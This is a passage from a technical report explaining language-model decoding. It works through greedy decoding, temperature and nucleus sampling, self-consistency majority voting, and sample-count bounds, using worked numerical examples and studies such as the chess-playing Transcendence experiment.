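# Sampling-then-aggregating decoding for language models: how greedy decoding, temperature sampling and majority voting form one family

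## What do greedy decoding, temperature sampling and self-consistency do?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. A *decoding rule* is the procedure that turns these probabilities into an output, and the same model can give quite different outputs under different rules. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next piece at every step. Temperature sampling draws the next piece at random, with a setting called the temperature that controls how strongly the draw favours likely pieces. Self-consistency runs the sampling several times on one question and returns the most common answer. All three are special cases of one procedure, which draws some number of outputs at some temperature and then combines them.

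### One token at a time

Language models generate text in *tokens*. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes generation as a loop. The network takes the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The decoder converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text. The loop then repeats with the longer text until the output ends.

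The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Listing every possible output with its probability and choosing from the list is infeasible. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ twenty-token continuations. Every decoding rule therefore uses a tiny part of the distribution, and the rules differ in which part they use.

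### Temperature

The function that converts scores into probabilities is the *softmax*. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced self-consistency, uses a question about a man on a 60-mile bike trip. He stops once after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks how far he rode between the stops. The second stop is at mile 45, so the answer is 25. Suppose a model has begun its working with "60 − 20" and has three candidates for the next token. An equals sign has score 2 and leads to 40, which fails to subtract the last 15 miles. A second minus sign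 has score 1 and leads to 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. A plus sign has score 0 and leads to 60 − 20 + 15 = 55. These scores are invented, but a real decoder does the same arithmetic.

| Temperature | "=" (score 2) | "−" (score 1) | "+" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| T = 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 0.000000002 |

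For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials at T = 1 are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the top token has probability 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0. The odds of one token over another are exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), so a one-point lead gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 at T = 1, 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 22,000 to 1 at T = 0.1. Temperature changes these odds but never the order of the tokens.

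As T falls towards 0, all the probability moves to the top token. Setting T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually just takes the top-scoring token. Even then, two runs can differ. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trace this to rounding. The server processes a prompt in a batch with other prompts, and the batch's size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they can swap two nearly tied tokens.

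Users cannot always set the temperature. Some newer hosted reasoning models reject a request that includes a temperature, and others silently ignore the value, according to *Options and Reasoning Effort* in the documentation of Nette, a web-programming framework.

### Picking the token

*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, with no random draw, and never revises a choice. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decoding methods, classes it as only an approximation to finding the model's most probable output. For example, suppose the first token is A with probability 0.5 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a text of probability 0.20, while the best text starting with B has probability 0.36.

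*Beam search* keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and again keeps only the most probable. With two beams, it would find the text that starts with B. Greedy decoding is beam search with one beam.

More search does not reliably give better text, though. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, ran beam search on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and got passages that repeat one university's name over and over. They also found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next, so a decoder that selects high-probability text has trouble getting out of the loop. Welleck and colleagues mention that in machine translation, exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty one. One explanation they discuss is that the most probable text can be untypical of what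 the model usually produces. For example, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur.

*Sampling* draws each token at random according to its probability. A program can do this by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picking the token whose segment contains a random number. In the bike example at T = 1, a number below 0.665 picks "=", one from there to 0.910 picks "−", and anything higher picks "+". The numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, so a run with the same seed and the same probabilities will repeat exactly. This report uses *sample* for one complete output drawn this way, including any reasoning in it.

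Plain sampling at T = 1 has its own trouble, which Holtzman and colleagues call the unreliable tail. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very small probability in a given context. Together they carry enough probability that a long text is likely to pick up a few, and one odd token becomes part of the context for everything after it. Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail. Two other common remedies cut it off:

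- *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those.
- *Top-p sampling*, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales and draws in the same way.

With p = 0.9 and T = 1, top-p sampling keeps "=" and "−" in the bike example, whose probabilities sum to 0.910, and rescales them to about 0.73 and 0.27. Top-k with k = 2 gives the same result here, but the two methods differ when the shape of the distribution changes. After "The capital of France is", a handful of tokens hold nearly all the probability, so k = 40 includes dozens of bad candidates. After "She picked up the", there may be hundreds of reasonable nouns, and k = 40 excludes most of them. Top-p was proposed because it lets the number of candidates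 vary with the context.

### Reasoning first, then an answer

For a question like the one about the bike trip, both the final number and the steps leading to it matter. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples in front of the question, each with its steps written out before the answer. One example adds up a boy's tennis balls in two short sentences and ends with "The answer is 11." A model that continues this pattern writes out steps for the new question as well. These intermediate steps are called a *chain of thought*.

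The steps help because every token the model writes becomes input for the next, so an answer that comes after "the second stop was at mile 45" can draw on that line. Wei and colleagues checked this by asking for the reasoning after the answer, and the benefit went away. Worked examples are not strictly necessary. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got models to reason by adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step." Newer reasoning models write long chains with no such cue. Hydari and Iqbal point out that these chains, visible or hidden, are still sequences of tokens, so differences between two of them may reflect only sampling.

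Before a program can compare answers, it must find them in the text, a step called *answer extraction*. Wang and colleagues' prompts set a format for the answer, so for arithmetic their parser takes the first number after "The answer is". Kojima and colleagues had no worked examples to set a format, so they called the model twice. The second prompt contains the question, the model's reasoning and a lead-in such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The parser then keeps the first text in the reply that looks like an answer, such as 375 from "probably 375 and 376".

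Current parsers mostly try several patterns in turn. For grade-school mathematics, the parser in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for a number after a row of hash marks, then a number in a LaTeX box, then a number after "the answer is", and finally the last number that stands alone. This fallback can pick the wrong number. If a chain ends "so he rode 25 miles between the stops, out of a total of 60", the parser reads 60 instead of 25.

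Extraction also has to treat different forms of the same answer as one, or "25", "25.0" and "25 miles" would count as three answers. Some outputs have no answer that a parser can find, perhaps because the text hit its length limit in the middle of the working. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records these outputs separately from wrong answers but still scores them as incorrect. Measured accuracy therefore depends on the parser as well as the model and the decoding rule.

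### The three steps of self-consistency

Self-consistency puts these parts together. The procedure of Wang and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Prompt the model for a chain of thought that ends in a final answer.
2. Draw several samples, each a separate chain with its own answer. Wang and colleagues drew 40 per question, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Extract the answer from each sample and return the most frequent one.

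If the m samples give answers a₁ to aₘ, the output is the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a], where 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if sample i gave answer a and 0 otherwise.

On the bike question, greedy decoding with PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, computed 60 − 20 and answered 40. Wang and colleagues print two sampled chains beside it. One subtracts both distances from 60. The other locates the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracts 20. Both arrive at 25. Add three invented samples to make five:

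| Sample | Working | Extracted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − 20 − 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 60 − 15 = 45, then 45 − 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 − 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 − 15 | 45 |
| 5 | 20 + 15 = 35, then 60 − 35 | 25 |

The vote returns 25, the answer in three of the five samples. This step is usually called *majority vote*, though the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. If sample 5 had ended in 55, the answer 25 would still have won with two votes. The vote compares only final answers, so samples 1, 2 and 5 all count towards 25 although they share no line of arithmetic. This is also why the method needs answers that a program can match exactly. Five summaries of a news story would all differ, and each would get one vote.

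### Why combine samples at all

The answer from a single sample depends partly on chance. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier finding that about 80% of the tokens in a chain of thought are close to certain, while the other 20% are "decision forks" where the reasoning could go more than one way. Suppose a chain of 100 tokens has 20 such forks, and the top token has probability 0.7 at each. A sample then follows the whole greedy path with probability 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Many of the departures only change the wording, but some change the answer, and a user who asks once can't tell which kind occurred.

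Greedy decoding removes randomness by always making the same choices for a given prompt, and if an early choice is bad, everything after it builds on the mistake. Experiments in *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) link this kind of error to sharp local drops in the model's token-level confidence along the greedy path. Repeating the run doesn't help because, apart from rounding differences, it produces the same text.

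The bike example shows how greedy decoding can miss the model's most probable answer. Suppose the model opens with "60 − 20" with probability 0.6 and by locating the second stop with probability 0.4. After the first opening, the T = 1 row of the table gives probabilities of 0.665 for 40, 0.245 for 25 and 0.090 for 55. After the second, the chain reaches 25 with probability 0.9 and stops too soon, at 45, with probability 0.1. Greedy decoding takes the more likely opening, then the more likely next token, and answers 40 every time. But the total probability of 40 is 0.6 × 0.665, or about 0.40, while the total for 25 is 0.6 × 0.245 + 0.4 × 0.9, or about 0.51. These totals form the model's *answer distribution*, which gives the probability of each final answer summed over all the reasoning that leads to it. One sample from this model gives the correct answer, 25, about half the time. A majority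 vote over many samples estimates the totals and picks the answer with the largest.

Wang and colleagues motivate majority voting with the assumption that a hard problem often has several correct lines of reasoning, which all lead to the same answer, whereas mistakes tend to lead to different answers. If the model instead puts most of its probability on one wrong answer, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return that answer, and greedy decoding may then do better. Voting also requires more computation, since five chains take about five times as many generated tokens as one.

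## What single rule contains greedy decoding, sampling and majority voting?

A program can run greedy decoding, temperature sampling and self-consistency with the same few lines of code. It needs four settings:

1. T, the temperature at which the model draws its samples
2. n, the number of samples
3. e, the extraction step, which takes from each sample the part that counts, such as the full text or only the final answer
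4. h, the aggregator, which turns the n extracted parts into one output

The program draws n independent samples y₁ to yₙ at temperature T and returns

h(e(y₁), e(y₂), …, e(yₙ))

For the five chains on the bike question, e extracts the answers 25, 25, 40, 45 and 25. If h is a majority vote, it returns 25. Changing h changes the decoding rule, even with the same five samples. The mean, for instance, would return 32, an answer none of the chains gave.

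Welleck and colleagues use almost the same form in their survey: a generator produces a list of N sequences and a function h merges them. Their generator can be anything, including beam search. Independent samples from one distribution are a narrower case, but they keep the mathematics simple because the probability of drawing a given list of samples is the product of their individual probabilities.

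The choice of aggregator is separate from the number of samples. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) points out that methods for saving samples, such as stopping early, don't determine which aggregator to use once the sample budget is fixed. The aggregator is also easy to change later, because a program can store the samples and try several aggregators on them.

T is shorthand for the whole rule that picks each token. Wang and colleagues, for example, also limited each draw from PaLM-540B to the 40 most probable tokens. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, unify these token-level rules in a scheme of their own. At each step they look for the distribution q over tokens that maximises

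Σᵥ q(v) s(v) − λΩ(q)

where s(v) is the model's score for token v, Ω is a penalty on the shape of the distribution, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, which is greedy decoding. If Ω is negative entropy, which is lowest when all tokens are equally likely, the solution is the softmax at temperature λ. Restricting which tokens may receive any probability gives top-k and top-p sampling. The scheme covers one token at a time, though, so it has no place for a vote over finished answers. Voting needs n, e and h as well.

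### The named rules as settings

| Decoding rule | T | n | What e keeps | What h does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | towards 0 | any | full text | anything that returns x when every sample is x |
| Plain sampling | 1 | 1 | full text | returns the only sample |
| Temperature sampling | any above 0 | 1 | full text | returns the only sample |
| Self-consistency | above 0 | more than 1 | final answer | returns the most frequent answer |
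| Best-of-N | above 0 | N | full text | returns the sample with the highest score |
| MBR decoding | above 0 | more than 1 | full text | returns the candidate with the lowest expected loss against the samples |

With n = 1 there is nothing to combine, and *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) lists a single sample as the special case of self-consistency with N = 1. Voting over two samples also makes no difference if the program breaks ties at random. An answer with probability p appears in both samples with probability p² and in exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case it wins the tie half the time. So the vote returns it with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as for one sample. Voting first makes a difference at n = 3.

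Self-consistency and best-of-N can use the same samples. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, write both as a search over N candidates for the one with the highest value. In self-consistency, the value is the number of samples that match the candidate, and in best-of-N it is a score from a reward function. Any probability on the correct answer helps best-of-N, whereas a majority vote needs the correct answer to be the most common one (*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, 2025). If one chain in ten is right, a good scorer can find it, but a vote will usually miss it.

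### When temperature 0 means greedy decoding

In the greedy row of the table, almost any aggregator works. As T falls towards 0, the probability that all n samples are the greedy text approaches 1, unless two tokens tie for the highest probability. The aggregator h then receives n copies of one text x. If h(x, x, …, x) = x, the output is x, regardless of how h treats samples that differ.

Most aggregators meet this condition. When every sample is x, a vote returns x because x has all the votes, and best-of-N returns x because it has no other candidate, however bad its scorer is. The mean also meets the condition, since the mean of five 40s is 40. The mean can return an answer that no sample contains, so an aggregator with this property can still reduce to greedy decoding.

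The condition fails when the aggregator rewrites what it receives. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists fusion beside consensus and scoring as a way to combine samples, and fusion writes a new text from them. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a trained version, in which a model reads all the samples in one long input and generates a final answer. Suppose such a model receives five identical chains that compute 60 − 20 and answer 40. It may add the missing subtraction and write 25. With this aggregator, T = 0 gives a revised greedy answer and n = 1 gives a revised sample. If the aggregating model samples its own tokens, the output can vary from run to run even when its inputs stay the same.

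Such a model is useful because it can revise. But this means that a comparison between greedy decoding and the aggregator at temperature 0 also measures the effect of the rewriting.

Universal self-consistency prompts a language model to choose the most consistent of several responses. The condition holds if the model gives the number of its choice and the program returns that response unchanged, but it may fail if the model rewrites the response, since the wording could change. A rule that declines to answer when the best score is too low also breaks the greedy case, because five identical chains can all score badly. Declining when agreement is too low doesn't break it, because identical chains agree completely.

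### One model, three answers

Suppose a model writes a first token (A, B or C) and then a continuation that ends in one of three answers (X, Y or Z). The probabilities below are invented.

| First token | Continuation | Answer | Probability of the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.45) | 0.4 | X | 0.18 |
| A (0.45) | 0.3 | Z | 0.135 |
| A (0.45) | 0.3, by another route | Z | 0.135 |
| B (0.35) | 0.6 | Y | 0.21 |
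| B (0.35) | 0.4 | Z | 0.14 |
| C (0.20) | 1.0 | Z | 0.20 |

Greedy decoding takes A, then the most probable continuation, and returns X. The most probable whole text, with probability 0.21, starts with B and ends in Y. The most probable answer is Z, because the probabilities of its four routes add up to 0.61. Each of the three answers is the most probable in some sense, and the example doesn't specify which is correct.

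Majority voting can return any of the three, depending on what the votes are for:

- **Tokens.** Draw many first tokens and keep the most frequent, which is A at 45%. Then draw many continuations of A and keep the most frequent, which leads to X at 40%. With enough draws this is greedy decoding, whatever the temperature.
- **Whole texts.** Draw many complete texts and return the most frequent. With enough draws this is the text that ends in Y.
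- **Answers.** Draw many complete texts and compare only their answers, as self-consistency does. With enough draws the vote returns Z.

Voting on whole texts works only for very short outputs, because long chains almost never come out the same twice. Voting on answers avoids this problem. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) shows that voting on answers is equivalent to keeping the full texts and counting two of them as a match whenever their answers agree, which makes self-consistency a form of MBR decoding with a particular loss.

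The example also shows that greedy decoding depends on how the vocabulary divides up the text. After A, the two continuations that lead to Z have probability 0.3 each, so greedy decoding picks the more probable one that leads to X. If a single token covered both continuations to Z, it would have probability 0.6, and greedy decoding would return Z. The vote on answers would give Z in either case, because it adds up the probabilities of all the routes to each answer before comparing answers.

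### Lowering the temperature changes the winner

All the figures so far are for T = 1. The answer distribution at T = 0.5 comes from squaring each probability, dividing by the sum of the squares at that step, and multiplying along each route as before. The first tokens have squares 0.2025, 0.1225 and 0.04, which add up to 0.365, so A rises from 0.45 to 0.555 and C falls from 0.20 to 0.110. After A, the continuation to X rises from 0.4 to 0.16 / 0.34 = 0.471. The probability of X is then 0.555 × 0.471 = 0.26. Other temperatures work the same way, with the power 1/T in place of the square.

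| Temperature | X | Y | Z | Vote with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.61 | Z |
| T = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.51 | Z |
| T = 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.35 | X |
| T = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.10 | X |

As the temperature falls, Z becomes less likely relative to X because each of the many routes to Z includes at least one token that isn't the model's most probable, and lower temperatures reduce the relative probability of such tokens. The only route to X uses the most probable token at both steps. X overtakes Z at about T = 0.29.

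The answer from a vote with unlimited samples therefore depends on the temperature. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimator, meaning that it estimates the distribution at the chosen temperature by drawing from it at random. At T = 1, a million samples very reliably give Z, and more samples won't change that to X. Raising n and lowering T both make the output more predictable, but here they lead to different answers.

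The vote ends at the greedy answer, X, whether n goes to infinity first or T goes to 0 first. If n goes to infinity at each temperature and T then falls, the vote settles on X once T is below 0.29. If T goes to 0 first, every sample is already X, so the number of samples doesn't matter. The vote settles on Z only if T stays fixed above 0.29 while n grows.

The order of summing and sharpening does matter. Sharpening a distribution means raising its probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them, so that likely outcomes become more likely and unlikely ones less likely. A vote with many samples at T = 1 in effect sums the probabilities of the routes to each answer and then picks the largest total, which is the extreme case of sharpening. Low-temperature sampling sharpens the choice of each token before the routes are summed, so most of the routes to Z have already lost probability by then.

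Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, give a more practical example. A model has to choose an action and gives probability 0.3 each to "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", with the remaining 0.1 on irrelevant replies. A user who lowers the temperature to suppress the irrelevant replies also suppresses "close door", because the first token "tap" has probability 0.6, the sum of two actions, against 0.3 for "close". At T = 0.5 the odds of "tap" over "close" rise from 2:1 to 4:1, although the model rated all three actions equally.

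### Temperature as unanimous agreement

Sampling a token at T = 1/n gives exactly the same distribution as requiring a unanimous vote among n tokens drawn independently from the model at T = 1. If the n tokens aren't all the same, we discard them all and draw n more, repeating until they are.

The proof is short. Let p(v) be the probability of token v at T = 1. The draws are independent, so all n of them are v with probability p(v)ⁿ. They agree on some token with probability Σᵤ p(u)ⁿ, where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Given that they agree, the probability that the token is v is

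p(v)ⁿ / Σᵤ p(u)ⁿ

The softmax gives p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / S, where S is the sum of the exponentials over the vocabulary. Then p(v)ⁿ = exp(n zᵥ) / Sⁿ. The factor Sⁿ is the same for every token and cancels, which leaves

exp(n zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(n zᵤ)

Since n zᵥ = zᵥ / (1/n), this is the softmax at temperature 1/n. If the draws are made at temperature T₀ instead of 1, the same steps give temperature T₀/n.

With n = 2, the first token in the example is A with probability 0.2025 / 0.365 = 0.555, the same as at T = 0.5 above. With n = 4, the probability is 0.71, the same as at T = 0.25.

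This method is unnecessary for an ordinary language model, where the program can divide the scores by T. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) use it in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* because their model has no scores to divide. The model generates a vector that stands for a chunk of several tokens, and the program can draw chunks from the model but can't compute their probabilities. Agreement between draws is the only information available, and it is enough to sample at temperature T.

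Their algorithm also covers temperatures that aren't of the form 1/n. For T = 0.7, the power is 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, which splits into a whole part of 1 and a fraction α ≈ 0.43. One draw supplies a candidate. The algorithm must then accept the candidate with probability p^α, where p is the candidate's own unknown probability. To do so it keeps drawing. A draw that matches the candidate accepts it. After the i-th draw that fails to match, the algorithm starts again from scratch with probability α/i and otherwise draws once more. The chance of acceptance, summed over every possible number of misses k, is

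p Σₖ (1 − p)ᵏ (1 − α)(1 − α/2)…(1 − α/k)

The sum is the binomial series for p^(α−1), so the total is exactly p^α.

The method's weakness is the number of draws it needs. Shao and colleagues derive an expected n / Σᵤ p(u)ⁿ draws per token for T = 1/n. For the first token in the example, that is about 5.5 draws at T = 0.5 and 69 at T = 0.25. Their more efficient version draws one large batch and counts the groups of n matching draws inside it. In their example for n = 2, one item appears three times among ten draws, another appears twice and five appear once. Three matching draws make three pairs and two make one pair, so the algorithm outputs the first item with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. If nothing in the batch appears n times, the algorithm lowers n until some item appears often enough. The result only approximates a draw at T = 1/n, but the error approaches zero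 as the batch grows.

This batch version is itself an aggregator, and the group size sets how much agreement it requires among the draws. With groups of one, it picks a draw from the batch at random, which is plain sampling. With pairs, it approximates sampling at T = 0.5. If the required group is as large as the whole batch, the algorithm lowers the requirement until only the most frequent item qualifies, then outputs that majority vote, breaking ties at random.

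The proof never uses the fact that the draws are tokens, so it applies equally to whole texts and to answers. Requiring four draws to match raises each item's probability to the fourth power, whether the items are tokens, texts or answers. In the example, these three choices give three different answer distributions.

| What the four draws must agree on | X | Y | Z | Winner as the number of matching draws grows |
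|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token in turn (T = 0.25) | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.35 | X |
| The whole text | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.47 | Y |
| The final answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | Z |

The winners are the same three answers that voting on tokens, whole texts and answers produced. Sharpening the whole text is called power sampling, and Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that it differs from lowering the temperature, a distinction they say people often miss. The difference again comes from the order of operations. To choose a first token, temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with each token and then raises the sum to a power, while power sampling raises each text's probability to the power before adding. Token C in the example has one certain continuation, so it loses no weight when the power is applied first. At power 2 its probability is 0.11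 under temperature sampling and 0.23 under power sampling. Power sampling still conflicts with voting because it too sharpens before it sums over answers, and Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that it often lowers the accuracy of a vote.

### An implicit vote among chess players

If temperature is a kind of vote among a model's own samples, it may also be a kind of vote among the people whose behaviour the model learned. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with chess in *Transcendence*. They took about a billion games from the online server Lichess and trained three small models, of 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character in a game's record. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The models never saw a board, a player's rating or the rules of chess. Each then played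 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths.

At a temperature of 0.001, which is nearly greedy, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of roughly 1500, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give about 1450 for the 1000 model. Either figure is far above the rating of the best player in that model's training games. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

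They explain that a model that fits its data perfectly learns the average of the players' move probabilities. At T = 1 it plays as if a player were picked at random for each move, and the average of several players can't be better than the best of them. Beating the best player therefore requires changing the distribution, which a low temperature does by concentrating the probability on the most popular move.

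Suppose two players in the same position each find the good move 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular blunder, which is different for each player. Averaging their move probabilities gives the good move 0.4 and each blunder 0.3. A greedy model trained on their games always plays the good move, even though each player blunders more often than not, because their blunders differ.

These are the same three probabilities that followed token A in the X, Y, Z example, where greedy decoding did not choose the most probable answer. The two 0.3s in that example were routes to the same answer, and greedy decoding failed to add them together, whereas in chess they are separate blunders and should not be added.

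The measurements fit the idea of averaging out mistakes. In its games, the 1000 model played Stockfish's first choice 22.6% of the time at T = 1, 25.1% at T = 0.75 and 29.6% at T = 0.001. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering T from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average. The gain was more than 5 points in some positions and small in many others, as one would expect if the low temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders.

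Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed to improve because the players in its training games were too alike. In common positions, players rated up to 1000 varied most in their choice of moves, and players rated up to 1500 varied least. When players disagree less, a vote can cancel fewer individual mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models whose training games differed in more than variety.

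"Vote" is also a loose word here, because a player who is sure of a move adds more to its total than one who is torn between several. The formal result covers only the limit as T goes to 0, where the most probable move gets all the probability. It also treats a move as a single choice, while the actual models wrote moves one character at a time. The probabilities of several knight moves that begin with the letter N can add up at the first character, as those of the two "tap" actions did, so the greedy move may not be the one the players chose most often.

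## What does a majority vote converge to, and how many samples does it need?

With enough samples, a majority vote returns the most probable answer in the model's answer distribution, whether or not that answer is correct.

A single sample is correct with probability p, the probability the model gives the correct answer. A majority vote over unlimited samples is always correct if that answer is the model's most probable one, and always wrong if another answer is. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, over a set of problems, the vote's expected accuracy approaches the fraction on which the correct answer is the most probable one, and that the gap shrinks exponentially with the number of samples.

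Measurements in Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), *Best-of-∞*, show how this plays out. They collected 85 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition. Four of the problems show the range:

| Problem | Correct samples out of 85 | Most frequent answer | Correct answer | Unlimited vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
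| 7 | 52 | 821 | 821 | right |
| 13 | 17 | 204 | 204 | right |
| 30 | 14 | 188 | 240 | wrong |
| 15 | 0 | 147 | 735 | wrong |

Over all 30 problems, 74.4% of the samples were correct, so a single sample per problem solves 22.3 problems on average. The most frequent answer was correct on 27 problems, or 90.0%. Compared with a single sample, voting lost 0.2 problems on the two where some samples were right but a wrong answer was more common, and gained 4.9 on the rest. The 90.0% is an estimate, since with 85 samples a wrong answer could still lead by chance on a close problem.

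The estimated limit was higher than the accuracy of a single sample in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark that Komiyama and colleagues measured. The gap ranged from 0.3 points for a model that already scored 94.7% to 23 points for one that scored 37.0%.

### The jury theorem

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each sample is correct with probability 0.6. A vote over five samples is right if at least three of them are:

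10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

With p = 0.4 the same sum gives 0.317. More samples push the two cases further apart.

| Samples | Vote right, p = 0.6 | Vote right, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, covers majority votes by independent jurors. If each juror reaches the right verdict with a probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the jury and approaches 1, whereas it approaches 0 if that probability is below one half.

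The threshold of one half applies only when there are two answers. With more, the correct answer only needs to be more probable than each rival, and its probability can be well under half. List and Goodin proved this version of the theorem in 2001. Suppose p is still 0.4, but the errors split between two wrong answers with probability 0.3 each. The correct answer is now the most probable, so the vote converges to it as the number of samples grows. With ties broken at random, five samples give the right answer 44.7% of the time, and 100 samples about 82% of the time.

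How the errors group together therefore matters as much as how many there are. GPT-OSS-20B's correct answer to problem 13 won with 20% of the samples. On problem 22 of the same competition, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning gave the correct answer in 28% of its samples, but the wrong answer 60671 got more votes. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so an extraction step that discarded answers outside that range would have removed 60671 from the vote.

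*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) shows how much a vote's accuracy can depend on whether the wrong answers agree. If eight of 20 stored samples are correct, a vote over nine drawn at random is right 20.5% of the time when the 12 wrong samples all agree and 97.8% of the time when they all differ. These cases look the same in a log that records only which samples were correct. Across 104 combinations of recent models and tasks, the vote's accuracy exceeded the rate at which correct answers won an outright majority by a median of 5.78 percentage points. The difference comes from questions where the right answer won with half the votes or fewer.

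Condorcet's p also applies to one question at a time. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of yes-or-no questions. If p = 0.6 on every question, its majority-vote accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. If it is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the others, voting changes nothing. The benchmark score alone is therefore not enough to predict how much voting will help.

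### A bound on the number of samples

The margin m, the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the runner-up, determines how quickly the vote converges. Let c be the most likely answer and j any rival, and let each sample score +1 if its answer is c, −1 if it is j, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is c's probability minus j's, which is at least m. In a vote of n samples, j can tie or beat c only if the average score is 0 or less, which is at least m below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded quantities falls far from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−nm²/2).

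With K possible answers there are K − 1 rivals. The chance that at least one of them catches up is no more than the sum of their individual chances, so

P(the vote misses c) ≤ (K − 1) exp(−nm²/2)

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, state this bound along with several tighter ones. To keep the chance of a miss below ε, it is enough to draw

n ≥ (2/m²) ln((K − 1)/ε)

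samples. For K = 4 and 95% confidence, ln(3/0.05) is 4.094. A margin of 0.4 then needs 12.5 × 4.094 = 51.2, so 52 samples. A margin of 0.1 needs 200 × 4.094 = 818.9, so 819. A margin four times smaller takes 16 times as many samples.

The bound is conservative. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, and ignores the fact that samples scoring 0 make the total less variable. A sharper bound comes from picking a number s above 1 and averaging s to the power of minus the total score. That average is at least as large as the probability that the total is 0 or less. Each sample multiplies it by p_c/s + p_j s + 1 − p_c − p_j, which is smallest at s = √(p_c/p_j). The result, for one rival, is

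P(j catches c) ≤ (1 − (√p_c − √p_j)²)ⁿ

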